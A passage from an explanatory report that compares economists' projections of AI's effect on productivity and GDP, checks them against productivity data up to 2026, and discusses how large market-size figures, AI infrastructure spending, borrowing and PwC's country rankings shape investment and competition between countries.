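| PwC (2017) | GDP up to 14% higher | World, by 2030 | 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP growth | Developed countries, ten years | 1.0 |

PwC's yearly rate is nine times Acemoglu's, but it is not an outlier, since it falls within the OECD's range and close to the WTO's rate. PwC differs more from the others in its dates. The WTO expects a similar total gain ten years later than PwC did, and most of the other economists start counting in 2024 or 2025, when more than half of PwC's fourteen years had passed.

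PwC's rate is also more ambitious because it covers more than the United States, and economists expect AI to raise productivity less elsewhere. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points to TFP growth in the US and up to 50% less in the other G7 countries. Haskel and Corrado base their estimates on past investment in software, research and data instead of on tasks. Their central estimate is up to 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the US but only about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*.

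### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's result comes from multiplying four numbers. Aghion and Bunel set them out:

- **Exposure:** AI could do or greatly speed up tasks that account for 19.9% of GDP.
- **Profitability:** Using AI would be worth the cost for 23% of those tasks.
- **Saving:** Where firms use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27%.
- **Labour share:** Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

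The first two figures give the share of the economy that AI affects within ten years (19.9% × 23% = 4.6%). The other two give the average saving on those tasks (27% × 57% = 15.4%). Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

The logic is hard to dispute for small changes. If AI makes a twentieth of the economy 15% cheaper, the whole economy gains a little under 1%. The inputs are much more questionable. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (the analysis of images), based on costs at the time. It is weak evidence about chatbots, and using it assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one on writing tasks and one on customer service.

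The exposure figure may also rest on a misreading. The study behind it sorted tasks into five classes by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and all of it. To make comparisons easier, it scored these classes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, when it meant 50% to 90%, and so left out the tasks with that score. Arnon includes them, gives slightly more weight to the class above, and finds that 40% of the economy is exposed. That change alone would double Acemoglu's result to about 0.14 points a year.

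### Why the other estimates are larger

The three teams that use this formula differ as follows:

| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 19.9% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.15 on average to 2035 | 0.68 |

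Aghion and Bunel's result is almost ten times Acemoglu's because the differences between their inputs and his multiply. Their exposure figure is 3.0 times his, their profitability figure 2.2 times and their saving 1.5 times, which gives a combined factor of 9.9.

Their 50% for profitability seems better founded than the 23%, because it allows for computing costs to keep falling by 22% a year. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Their 40% saving relies partly on an experiment that Acemoglu had excluded as too narrow, in which programmers finished one task 56% faster. They also used a higher figure for customer service, where the gain began at 14% and grew to about 25% within a few months as staff got used to the AI assistant.

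The 60% for exposure is the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP. Combining all the lowest inputs they found in the literature gives 0.07 points, and combining all the highest gives 1.24, so Acemoglu's estimate is the bottom of their range.

Arnon's average is lower than Aghion and Bunel's partly because he models how slowly firms adopt AI. He projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, with a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. After that, he expects growth to fall back almost to its old rate, with the economy remaining a few per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

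The OECD economists also include the effects that one part of the economy has on another, which can reduce the total gain. If AI makes accountancy cheap but not haircuts, people spend a growing share of their income on haircuts and other services that AI hasn't improved, and this slows average productivity growth.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate based on past technologies rather than on tasks. Annual US productivity growth rose by 0.8 percentage points during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2007, and European growth rose by 1.3 points when factories reorganised around electricity in the 1920s. If AI matches those episodes, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, so they expect AI's gains in the next few years, counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s. Counting from ChatGPT's release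 would put the gains in the 2050s.

The WTO's 13.2% should not count as separate support for the high estimates, because it builds on Aghion and Bunel's figures for the United States. According to their 2026 presentation, *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all*, WTO staff adjusted those figures for each country's jobs and digital infrastructure. They also added savings in trade costs, such as 30% less paperwork, mostly from a survey of businesses.

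The number also predates September 2026. *Through the looking glass*, a staff paper by Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), gives it as the result of the most favourable scenario. The presentation gives 12.0% and 12.2% for two others. A Chinese news headline later reported the best case as what the WTO "expects".

### When growth feeds on itself

All the task calculations leave out the possibility that AI will speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while setting aside the channels that could matter most. Aghion and Bunel accept that their estimate may be too low for this reason, and Arnon lists innovation and new products among the things his model omits.

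Models of explosive growth start from this channel. If AI can do the work of both researchers and other employees, more output pays for more computers, the computers do more research, and the discoveries raise output again. Slow growth in the number of human researchers limits this loop. If machines can replace them, the growth rate itself can keep rising. In one model that Karger and colleagues review, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do practically all human work, and output doubles in just over four years.

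Acemoglu's formula could never give such a result. Even if AI could do every task, were always worth using and cut labour costs to nothing, the formula's four inputs would multiply to a one-time gain of 57%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so someone who expects a very large change has no reason to use it.

The case for explosive growth depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If some steps still need people, slow experiments or official approval, those steps limit growth. Aghion and Bunel point out that a database of several million possible new materials is worth little until somebody makes and tests them. Erdil and Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2024, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

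### Estimates built on older AI

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel all relied on experiments with early tools: the late-2022 version of ChatGPT, a programming assistant that completes lines of code, and software that suggests replies to customer-service staff. In each experiment, a person did the job with AI's help. None of them tested agents like today's, which can carry out long programming and research tasks on their own. The exposure figure of 19.9% also comes from a 2023 assessment of what language models could do. Goldman Sachs made its estimate the same year and assumed that AI could not handle the harder tasks on its difficulty scale.

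Better AI affects three of the four inputs because it can do more tasks, save more on each and cost less. The low estimates therefore probably understate what today's AI could eventually add. They may still be right about the next few years if companies adopt AI slowly.

Few of these economists have changed their numbers. Haskel and Corrado cite the 2025 version of Acemoglu's paper for 0.12 points of labour productivity growth, which is 0.07 points of TFP growth divided by his labour share of 57%. Aghion and Bunel later repeated their 2024 estimates in *Ignore the doomsayers*. The WTO's 13.2% is based on the same inputs, so a figure in the news in September 2026 depends on experiments from 2023 or earlier.

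The OECD economists raised their estimate of AI's boost to TFP growth from 0.25–0.6 percentage points to 0.3–0.9, according to a later abstract of *Miracle or Myth?* quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

New AI capabilities may not reduce economists' disagreement much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

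### Productivity since ChatGPT

American productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

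The timing of the faster productivity growth does not fit AI very well, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration later, to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was about a month old, and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. Growth in the most recent year was slower than that, although more companies were using better AI.

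The data are also too noisy to reveal a small effect. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That change of 0.2 percentage points is as large as the most Arnon expects AI to add in any year, and about twice Acemoglu's estimate. If either is right, nobody will be able to see AI's contribution in these statistics for years.

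AI is only one possible explanation for the recent figures. In the third quarter of 2026, American output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Companies may have needed fewer new staff because of AI, or they may have been reluctant to hire for other reasons and got more out of the people they had. However, Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring is holding productivity back.

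Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is consistent with the WTO's model, in which owners of capital gain about 18% in real terms and workers gain between 3% and 7%, but it is weak evidence for the model because labour's share was falling long before ChatGPT.

British figures are similar. Output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles in *Q3 2026*. Yearly growth on this measure fell from 4.1% to 1.6% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, so a single good reading means little. The Office for National Statistics had also just changed how it counts hours, and the new method gives faster productivity growth than the old survey did. Since 2019, output per hour has risen by 8.8%, or about 1.2% a year.

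Forecasts of world GDP don't show a boom either. The WTO expects growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 2.9% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct* (2026). PwC's projection implied about 4.0% a year with AI and 3.0% without it. AI could still have added to growth, because a war in the Middle East and other shocks may have pushed growth without AI well below 3.0%.

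### Large gains on small parts of the work

At the level of single tasks, researchers have measured much larger effects. Arnon lists seven studies of generative AI. One is the customer-service study with the 14% gain. In the other six:

- Office workers wrote 40% faster, and the quality of their work rose by 18%.
- Software developers completed 26% more tasks in one study, and programmers worked 56% faster in another.
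- Management consultants completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster.
- Job applicants who had AI help with their CVs were 8% more likely to find work, and AI interviewers led to 17% more people starting jobs.

Arnon puts the average saving in labour costs at about 25%. This is a rough estimate because the last two studies measure hiring, not costs. The researchers also mostly chose tasks that suited AI.

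A 25% saving on some tasks can easily be too small to see in national statistics. In the second half of 2024, 26.4% of American workers used generative AI at work. If each of them used it for a tenth of their work and saved 25% of the time on that part, total labour costs would fall by about 0.7%. Output would rise by roughly 0.4%, or 0.2 points a year over two years, if people used all the time saved productively. The one-tenth is an invented figure, but it would have to be several times larger before anyone could detect the effect in GDP.

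People have adopted generative AI somewhat faster than earlier technologies. Personal computers, the internet and cloud computing each took about a decade to reach 40% to 50% of workers. But these surveys count an employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email as a user, whereas the large projections assume that companies will rebuild whole processes around AI. In late 2025, The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* still described adoption by companies as limited but rising, especially among large ones. Arnon's data also show that 33.7% of adults used generative AI outside work. Much of their gain is consumer surplus, which GDP does not count.

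### Building AI and using it

AI is also already adding to growth through companies' heavy spending on data centres. This spending counts towards GDP as investment when it happens, whether or not the computers are later put to good use. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on data centres and imports $60 billion of the equipment. Its GDP rises by up to $40 billion that year, and the other $60 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the equipment. The gain from using AI comes later, when other companies produce more with the same staff and machines.

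The boom is easiest to see in trade. AI-enabling goods such as chips and servers accounted for 47% of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, Xinhua reports, and trade in them was 67% higher than a year earlier. The WTO's category is broad. It covered about 17% of all world trade in 2025 and includes some raw materials and goods that aren't used for AI.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated spending on AI. In March 2026 the WTO predicted that goods trade would grow by 1.9% that year. By October it had raised the forecast to 3.9%, partly because companies were investing more in AI than it had expected. Forecasts of chip sales were further off. In May 2023, financial analysts expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to take in about $7 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia itself forecast $11 billion, and it took in $13.5 billion.

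These misses are a good reason not to assume that every AI forecast is too high. But they concern what companies spend on AI, while PwC's $15.7 trillion figure is a projection of the world's economic gain from using it. AI companies' sales don't measure that gain either, because they can beat every forecast before customers know whether their purchases were worthwhile.

Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If spending rises from $400 billion to $800 billion, it adds $400 billion to GDP growth that year. If it then stays at $800 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year.

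### The 2030 figures, four years early

Most of the economists' estimates imply that AI will add far less than 14% to world GDP by 2030. If each yearly rate in the table applied in full from the end of 2025, after five years AI would have added 0.5% to output on Acemoglu's estimate, about 4% on the WTO's and 5% on Aghion and Bunel's. The top of the OECD range, which is for the countries with the most to gain, gives 6.7%. Even PwC's slowest scenario, a gain of $11.2 trillion, amounts to almost 10%.

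PwC's own timetable is another reason for doubt. In its main scenario, the productivity gains are worth $6.6 trillion in 2030, or nearly 6% of baseline GDP, but they level off after about 2025, so most of them should have appeared by now. If AI had caused the whole acceleration in American productivity since 2019, it would have added almost 5% to output per hour. That is close to PwC's schedule, but it includes three years of growth from before ChatGPT was released.

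If AI has raised world output by 1% so far, it would have to add about 3.1 points to growth in each of the next four years for the gain to reach 14% in 2030. World growth would then need to be roughly twice what the WTO expects for 2027. If the gain is still only 2% at the end of 2028, AI would have to add 5.7 points to growth in each of the remaining two years.

IDC's projection for 2030, 3.7% of world GDP, is much easier to reach. It is slightly below the WTO's pace. It also includes spending on data centres, so it could come true even if the companies that use AI gain little from it.

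PwC's number could still prove right, or too low, mainly if growth becomes explosive. An economy that grew by 18% in one year instead of 3% would end that year almost 15% larger than its baseline, which is more than PwC projected for fourteen years. GDP figures to late 2026 show no sign of this, but explosive growth could be near without showing up in them, because AI could transform research some time before the results reached factories, hospitals and shops. Without explosive growth, a 14% gain is very unlikely by 2030 but quite plausible some time in the 2040s.

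## Do large projections drive investment in AI?

A forecast that is wrong about 2030 can still change what companies build in 2026. When a forecast changes the outcome it describes by changing what people do, the effect is called performativity. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). After traders in Chicago began using a formula to price share options in the 1970s, prices moved closer to those the formula gave. They moved away again after the stock market crash of 1987, and MacKenzie suspects that trading strategies built on the same theory made the crash worse.

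A large projection for AI could likewise become more or less accurate because people act on it. If it persuades companies to build data centres, computing gets cheaper, more firms adopt AI, and the projected gain becomes more likely. But if companies build too much and lenders then become unwilling to lend, firms could adopt AI more slowly than if nobody had published the projection.

### From a projection to a data centre

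A projection could lead to spending through these steps:

1. An analyst publishes a large figure for what AI will be worth.
2. A company uses it to estimate its total addressable market (TAM), its revenue if it won every possible customer.
3. The company puts the TAM in a pitch to investors, or in its prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares to the public.
4. Analysts and investors use the TAM to support a valuation.
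5. The company raises money at that valuation and spends it on chips and data centres.

The third step is the best documented. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in its May prospectus. Musk called this the largest market in human history, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026), and the figure excludes China and Russia. AI accounts for 93% of it, mostly software for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

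Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have gone further. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the company would probably tell investors its potential market was above $30 trillion. This is weaker evidence than a number in a filed prospectus because it describes a planned pitch.

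The link from published projections to these TAMs is harder to document. SpaceX did build on other people's numbers. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors checked the seven components of the company's total against the outside sources it cited. But a company can reach $30 trillion without a forecast of AI's value. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*, Anthropic reportedly got most of its total by counting what employers already pay people to do work such as accounting, engineering and law.

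### A market made of wages

People who calculate a total addressable market (TAM) from wages assume that AI companies could charge as much as employers pay the workers. Suppose an employer pays someone $60,000 a year to process invoices. If AI does the job for $60,000, the seller collects the full wage, but the employer saves nothing and has little reason to switch. If AI does it for $10,000, the employer saves $50,000, but the seller earns only a sixth of the wage. Adding this kind of TAM to an estimate of what AI will save its users therefore counts the same dollars twice, as both the seller's revenue and the customer's savings.

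The $30 trillion total is also more than half of what the world's workers earn, assuming they receive roughly half of world GDP. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that implies a world GDP of about $111 trillion in 2026. Listed American technology companies had combined sales of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a tenth of the $30 trillion.

Axios compared SpaceX's total addressable market (TAM) with US GDP, and Nolan (2026) did the same for Anthropic's in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. The comparison conveys the scale, but TAM measures potential revenue, which includes what a business pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each business adds.

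A TAM that large can make almost any price look modest. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year to be worth $2 trillion, the price under discussion in August 2026, if the AI market matures in ten years. That is half the current revenue of all listed technology companies. An investor who starts from a $30 trillion TAM may still think it is cautious, because it is only 4% of the total. Damodaran called the TAM a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and described the $22 trillion estimate for xAI as "more hallucination than estimate".

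Uber, for comparison, estimated in its 2019 prospectus that the worldwide market for personal transport was worth $5.7 trillion. In 2024 customers spent about $163 billion on all of Uber's services, including food delivery and freight, which is less than 3% of that estimate. Uber had still become profitable by then. The estimate was a poor guide to Uber's sales, but that didn't make the company a bad investment.

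### How much companies are spending

Large technology companies are investing heavily in AI, whatever role projections play in their decisions. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers equipment, energy and leases, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Some of the leases run for up to 30 years, so the companies won't spend it all soon.

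For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs, which counts other companies too, puts worldwide AI investment at around $1 trillion in 2026 and expects it to rise from 0.9% of world GDP that year to 1.4% in 2028.

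AI companies that rent their computers have also made large spending commitments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted about $800 billion of commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts the total at nearly $901 billion by November. Much of this money will go to cloud companies, which need it to pay for their own data centres, so adding it to the $3 trillion would count some of the same investment twice.

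### What the spending has to earn back

Investors can also start with the money spent and calculate how much revenue or profit would justify it. The published estimates seem to contradict each other because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What AI has to bring in | What that would justify |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely | A 10% return on current AI infrastructure |
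| McKinsey | About $760 billion of profit a year | About $7 trillion of infrastructure by 2030 |
| Damodaran | $5 trillion of revenue a year after ten years, or over $8 trillion after fifteen | A combined market value of $5 trillion for AI companies |
| Jassem | $6 trillion of revenue by 2031 | AI companies' costs |

JPMorgan's estimate comes from The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, and McKinsey's comes from IANS. The $6 trillion figure is in *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026), a graphic for The National that compares it with the size of national economies.

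The $760 billion is profit and the $6 trillion is revenue, so the two figures are much closer than they look. If AI companies keep 20% of their revenue as profit, as Damodaran assumes for the industry, they need $3.8 trillion of revenue to make $760 billion. At 13%, they need almost $6 trillion.

Double counting could account for some of the remaining gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. So if a customer pays Anthropic $100, about $48 goes to companies that supply computing, and some of that goes to chip makers. Adding up the revenue of all these companies counts the $100 sale as at least $148. Adding up their profits avoids this problem.

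On McKinsey's figure, a profit of $760 billion a year is a return of about 11% on $7 trillion, but only if it is left after companies have paid to replace worn-out equipment. If they also had to recover the original $7 trillion from it while paying investors 10% a year, they would need about 27 years, and few chips will still be worth running by then. To recover the money in ten years with the same 10% return, they would need about $1.14 trillion a year, and in five years about $1.85 trillion a year.

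For comparison, the consultancy Bain estimates that the internet added $1.1 trillion to annual profits over 20 years. AI would have to add about 70% as much, and much sooner.

Damodaran starts from share prices instead of construction costs. If investors want a return of 10% a year, companies worth $5 trillion today must be worth about $13 trillion in ten years. His result implies that they would then sell for about 13 times their yearly profit, so they would need $1 trillion of profit, or $5 trillion of revenue at a 20% margin. If investors wait fifteen years, the revenue they need rises to over $8 trillion because the companies must be worth more by then.

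These sums show what has to happen for investors to do well, but they are not evidence that it will happen. A reader could easily mistake "AI companies need $6 trillion" for a forecast of their sales.

### The internet traffic that didn't double every 100 days

In one well-documented case, a false number encouraged companies to build too much. In the late 1990s, executives at UUNET, the internet business of the American telephone company WorldCom, claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), which made it look like an official statistic.

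Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, checked UUNET's claim about internet growth against the traffic data they could find. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they estimated that traffic was roughly doubling every year. In 1995 and 1996, when the web was taking off, traffic had grown about as fast as UUNET claimed, and people kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed.

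Over five years, traffic grows 32-fold if it doubles every year and more than 300,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A company that believed the second rate could justify laying a great deal of optical fibre even if it expected to lose most of its market share.

Companies laid far more fibre than they could use, prices for carrying data collapsed, and many of the builders went bankrupt. Odlyzko argued in *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) that myths about traffic had inflated the bubble. They probably did contribute, because network operators needed an estimate of traffic to decide how much to build, and the estimate many of them used was wrong by a huge factor.

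But other factors also contributed to the investment. Money was easy to raise, a 1996 law had opened American telecommunications to new competitors, and WorldCom was later found to have committed a giant accounting fraud. The amount of unused fibre also makes the mistake look bigger than it was. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so it made sense to lay spare strands while it was open. Engineers then found ways to send far more data down each strand, which added to the surplus.

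UUNET's claim about traffic described the present, so anyone with good data could show that it was false, whereas nobody can yet do that for an AI projection for 2030. Headline projections are also much less useful for planning. An operator could use a traffic growth rate to decide how much fibre to order, but Microsoft can't use a projected $15.7 trillion of extra world GDP to decide how many chips to buy. A closer parallel to UUNET's claim would be a false claim about how quickly demand for AI computing is growing.

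### Would companies have spent the money anyway?

The best alternative explanation is that companies are investing to meet existing demand. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, lists a shortage of computing capacity among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. A company without enough capacity to serve its customers has reason to rent more computers, whatever consultancies project.

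The timing fits this explanation too. PwC published its $15.7 trillion figure in 2017, but the spending boom came only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the projection had been enough to start a boom, companies probably would not have waited more than five years. They may have needed both a large expected return and a product that made it believable, but only the product was new in 2022.

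Current demand can't justify the spending by itself, though. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If computing still takes 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, spreading its $800 billion of commitments evenly over ten years would require average revenue of about $167 billion a year, and spreading them over five years would require about $333 billion. So Anthropic is betting that its sales will average between two and a half and five times their recent level. This is a forecast about one company's customers, and even $333 billion is only about 1% of the reported $30 trillion TAM, so the commitments could make sense even if the TAM were too high by a factor of ten.

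Anthropic's valuation swung widely while the TAM stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the TAM didn't determine what investors would pay. The price under discussion was $2 trillion in August and $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion in late October. On 10 November the company set a target of up to $1.02 trillion (Sorace, 2026, *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*). According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November. Singh found that the prospectus could support a valuation of either $1 trillion or $1.3 trillion, depending on how the shares are counted. That difference may explain some of the swing, but it is too small to explain all of it.

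Investors had more immediate concerns than large projections. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) lists high spending, debt, regulation and doubts about whether AI companies can turn growth into profit. Damodaran had expected investors to price the company on its annualized revenue. The Next Web reports that SpaceX's share price fell after it listed, despite its record total addressable market (TAM).

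Even professional analysts sometimes start from a valuation and then work out what would justify it. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, asks what Anthropic's prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

Large projections could still affect investment, since there is good experimental evidence that published numbers can change what firms do. In *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (2020), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele used a survey that told some Italian firms, chosen at random, the recent inflation rate. Firms that came to expect higher inflation as a result raised their prices, sought more credit, and cut employment and investment. AI projections may have a much weaker effect, because inflation affects a firm's costs next month, while a projection for AI in 2030 is remote and vague. Nobody seems to have run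 a similar experiment with AI projections.

Projections probably matter most when a company needs other people's money. An executive whose firm has spare cash and a waiting list of customers can rely on internal sales data, but one seeking billions from outside investors for a market that barely exists has to persuade them that it could become large. Projections can also protect managers from blame, because a data centre that turns out to be a mistake is easier to defend if every consultancy had predicted trillions. Damodaran thinks the big cloud companies spent partly because they believed in AI's promise and partly because they feared missing out. A large published figure could strengthen both the belief and the fear.

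### Borrowed money

AI investment now relies more on outside money. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

In late November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank also judged that share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

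Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, and the AI company can show investors a large new data centre, but no outside customer has bought anything yet. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic, which by Parekh's count has promised about $115 billion to Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as primarily strategic business partners. Such deals can be sensible, since Google may know better than most investors what Anthropic is worth. But if AI revenue disappoints, the supplier can lose both its largest customer and its investment.

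A projection could do damage even if it didn't cause the boom, because lenders, suppliers and shareholders who rely on similar expectations would all be wrong at the same time if those expectations failed. A bank that would survive one bad loan may not survive many that fail for the same reason. In its warning, the Bank of England describes how far a shock would spread and does not forecast that AI profits will fall short.

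### What a bust would leave behind

Some people argue that overbuilding benefits the public because the infrastructure remains after investors lose their money. The fibre laid in the 1990s later carried online video and cloud computing, and it was cheap partly because the companies that paid for it had failed. Without the traffic myth, the world might have had less capacity when it eventually needed it.

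The argument is weaker for AI, because much of the money goes on chips. Fibre can stay in the ground for decades, but an AI chip may be worth little after five or six years because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres, with 60% going on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power connections that last thirty, and all of it loses value evenly. If demand takes five years to arrive, about $333 billion of useful infrastructure will be left, compared with about $833 billion if everything lasted thirty years.

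The assets that survive could still be valuable. Connections to the electricity grid take years to obtain, and an empty data centre sold cheaply would help its next owner. Companies would also keep their software and trained models, though these go out of date too. But people who defend overbuilding leave out the other projects that could have used the money, electricity and engineers. They also assume that the losses stay with investors who can afford them, which is less likely the more of the boom is paid for with debt.

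## How do the figures enter competition between countries?

PwC's 2017 report ranks the regions of the world by how much AI could add to their output in 2030. PwC put China first, with a gain of up to 26% of GDP, and North America second, with about 14%. In its technical report, PwC divided each region's gain between higher productivity and better products:

| Region | Gain in 2030, % of GDP | From productivity | From better products | Gain in dollars |
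|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 | $7.0 trillion |
| North America | 14.5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | $3.7 trillion |
| Southern Europe | 11.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 | $0.7 trillion |
| Developed Asia | 10.4 | 3.9 | 6.5 | $0.9 trillion |
| Northern Europe | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 | $1.8 trillion |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | $1.2 trillion |
| Latin America | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.7 | $0.5 trillion |

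Some journalists read the ranking as a contest. Quartz reported on the day of publication that almost half of the gains would go to China, and ITPro's *AI may eat jobs, but it'll boost GDP* said that "China stands to win the most". PwC had encouraged this reading by calling the total a "prize" and describing value as "up for grabs". PwC also wrote on its website that the greatest gains "will be" in China, whereas the report said they "are likely to be" there.

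If there is a single prize, whatever China wins is lost to everyone else. PwC's model doesn't work like that.

### A ranking in which every region gains

In PwC's model, AI makes every region richer, partly through trade. Much of the gain that Latin America and Northern Europe get from better products comes from trading with the countries that lead in AI. Africa, Oceania and the rest of Asia gain 5.6%, even though PwC expected developing countries to adopt much less AI. Competition lowers some gains. For example, PwC expected Chinese exports to slightly reduce Northern Europe's productivity gain towards 2030. But on these numbers, a European government should mostly welcome Chinese adoption of AI.

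PwC ranked China first for economic gains from AI, although it expected North America, Northern Europe and developed Asia to adopt AI fastest, with China somewhere in the middle. China gains more partly because its workers start from lower productivity, so the same technology improves their output by more. Its markets are also slightly less competitive, so new firms push prices down further, and it exports a great deal.

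China's lead also depends heavily on PwC's weakly supported estimate of how Chinese productivity responds to AI. If the estimate for Britain were used instead and nothing else changed, China's total gain would be about 16% of GDP, barely ahead of North America's.

The dollar figures exaggerate China's lead further. PwC's projected gain for China of $7.0 trillion, or 26.1% of GDP, implies that its economy would reach about $27 trillion in 2030 without AI. The same calculation gives $25.5 trillion for North America. PwC's baseline therefore had China overtaking North America by 2030, but in 2025 China's economy was still only about two thirds the size of the United States' at market exchange rates.

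A government could accept all of this and still worry about how its country ranks. Political scientists distinguish absolute gains (whether a country is better off) from relative gains (whether it is better off compared with a rival). By PwC's percentages, both China and North America gain, but China's economy grows by about 10% relative to North America's. That shift matters little to a household in Ohio, but it might matter to a defence ministry, because a larger economy can pay for a larger army.

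### Britain: three numbers in under ten years

In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed Britain's AI industry for the government. They supported their 18 recommendations on training, research and access to data with an Accenture estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035, raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%. The UK government (2017) presented the recommendations as a way to "stay ahead of the competition".

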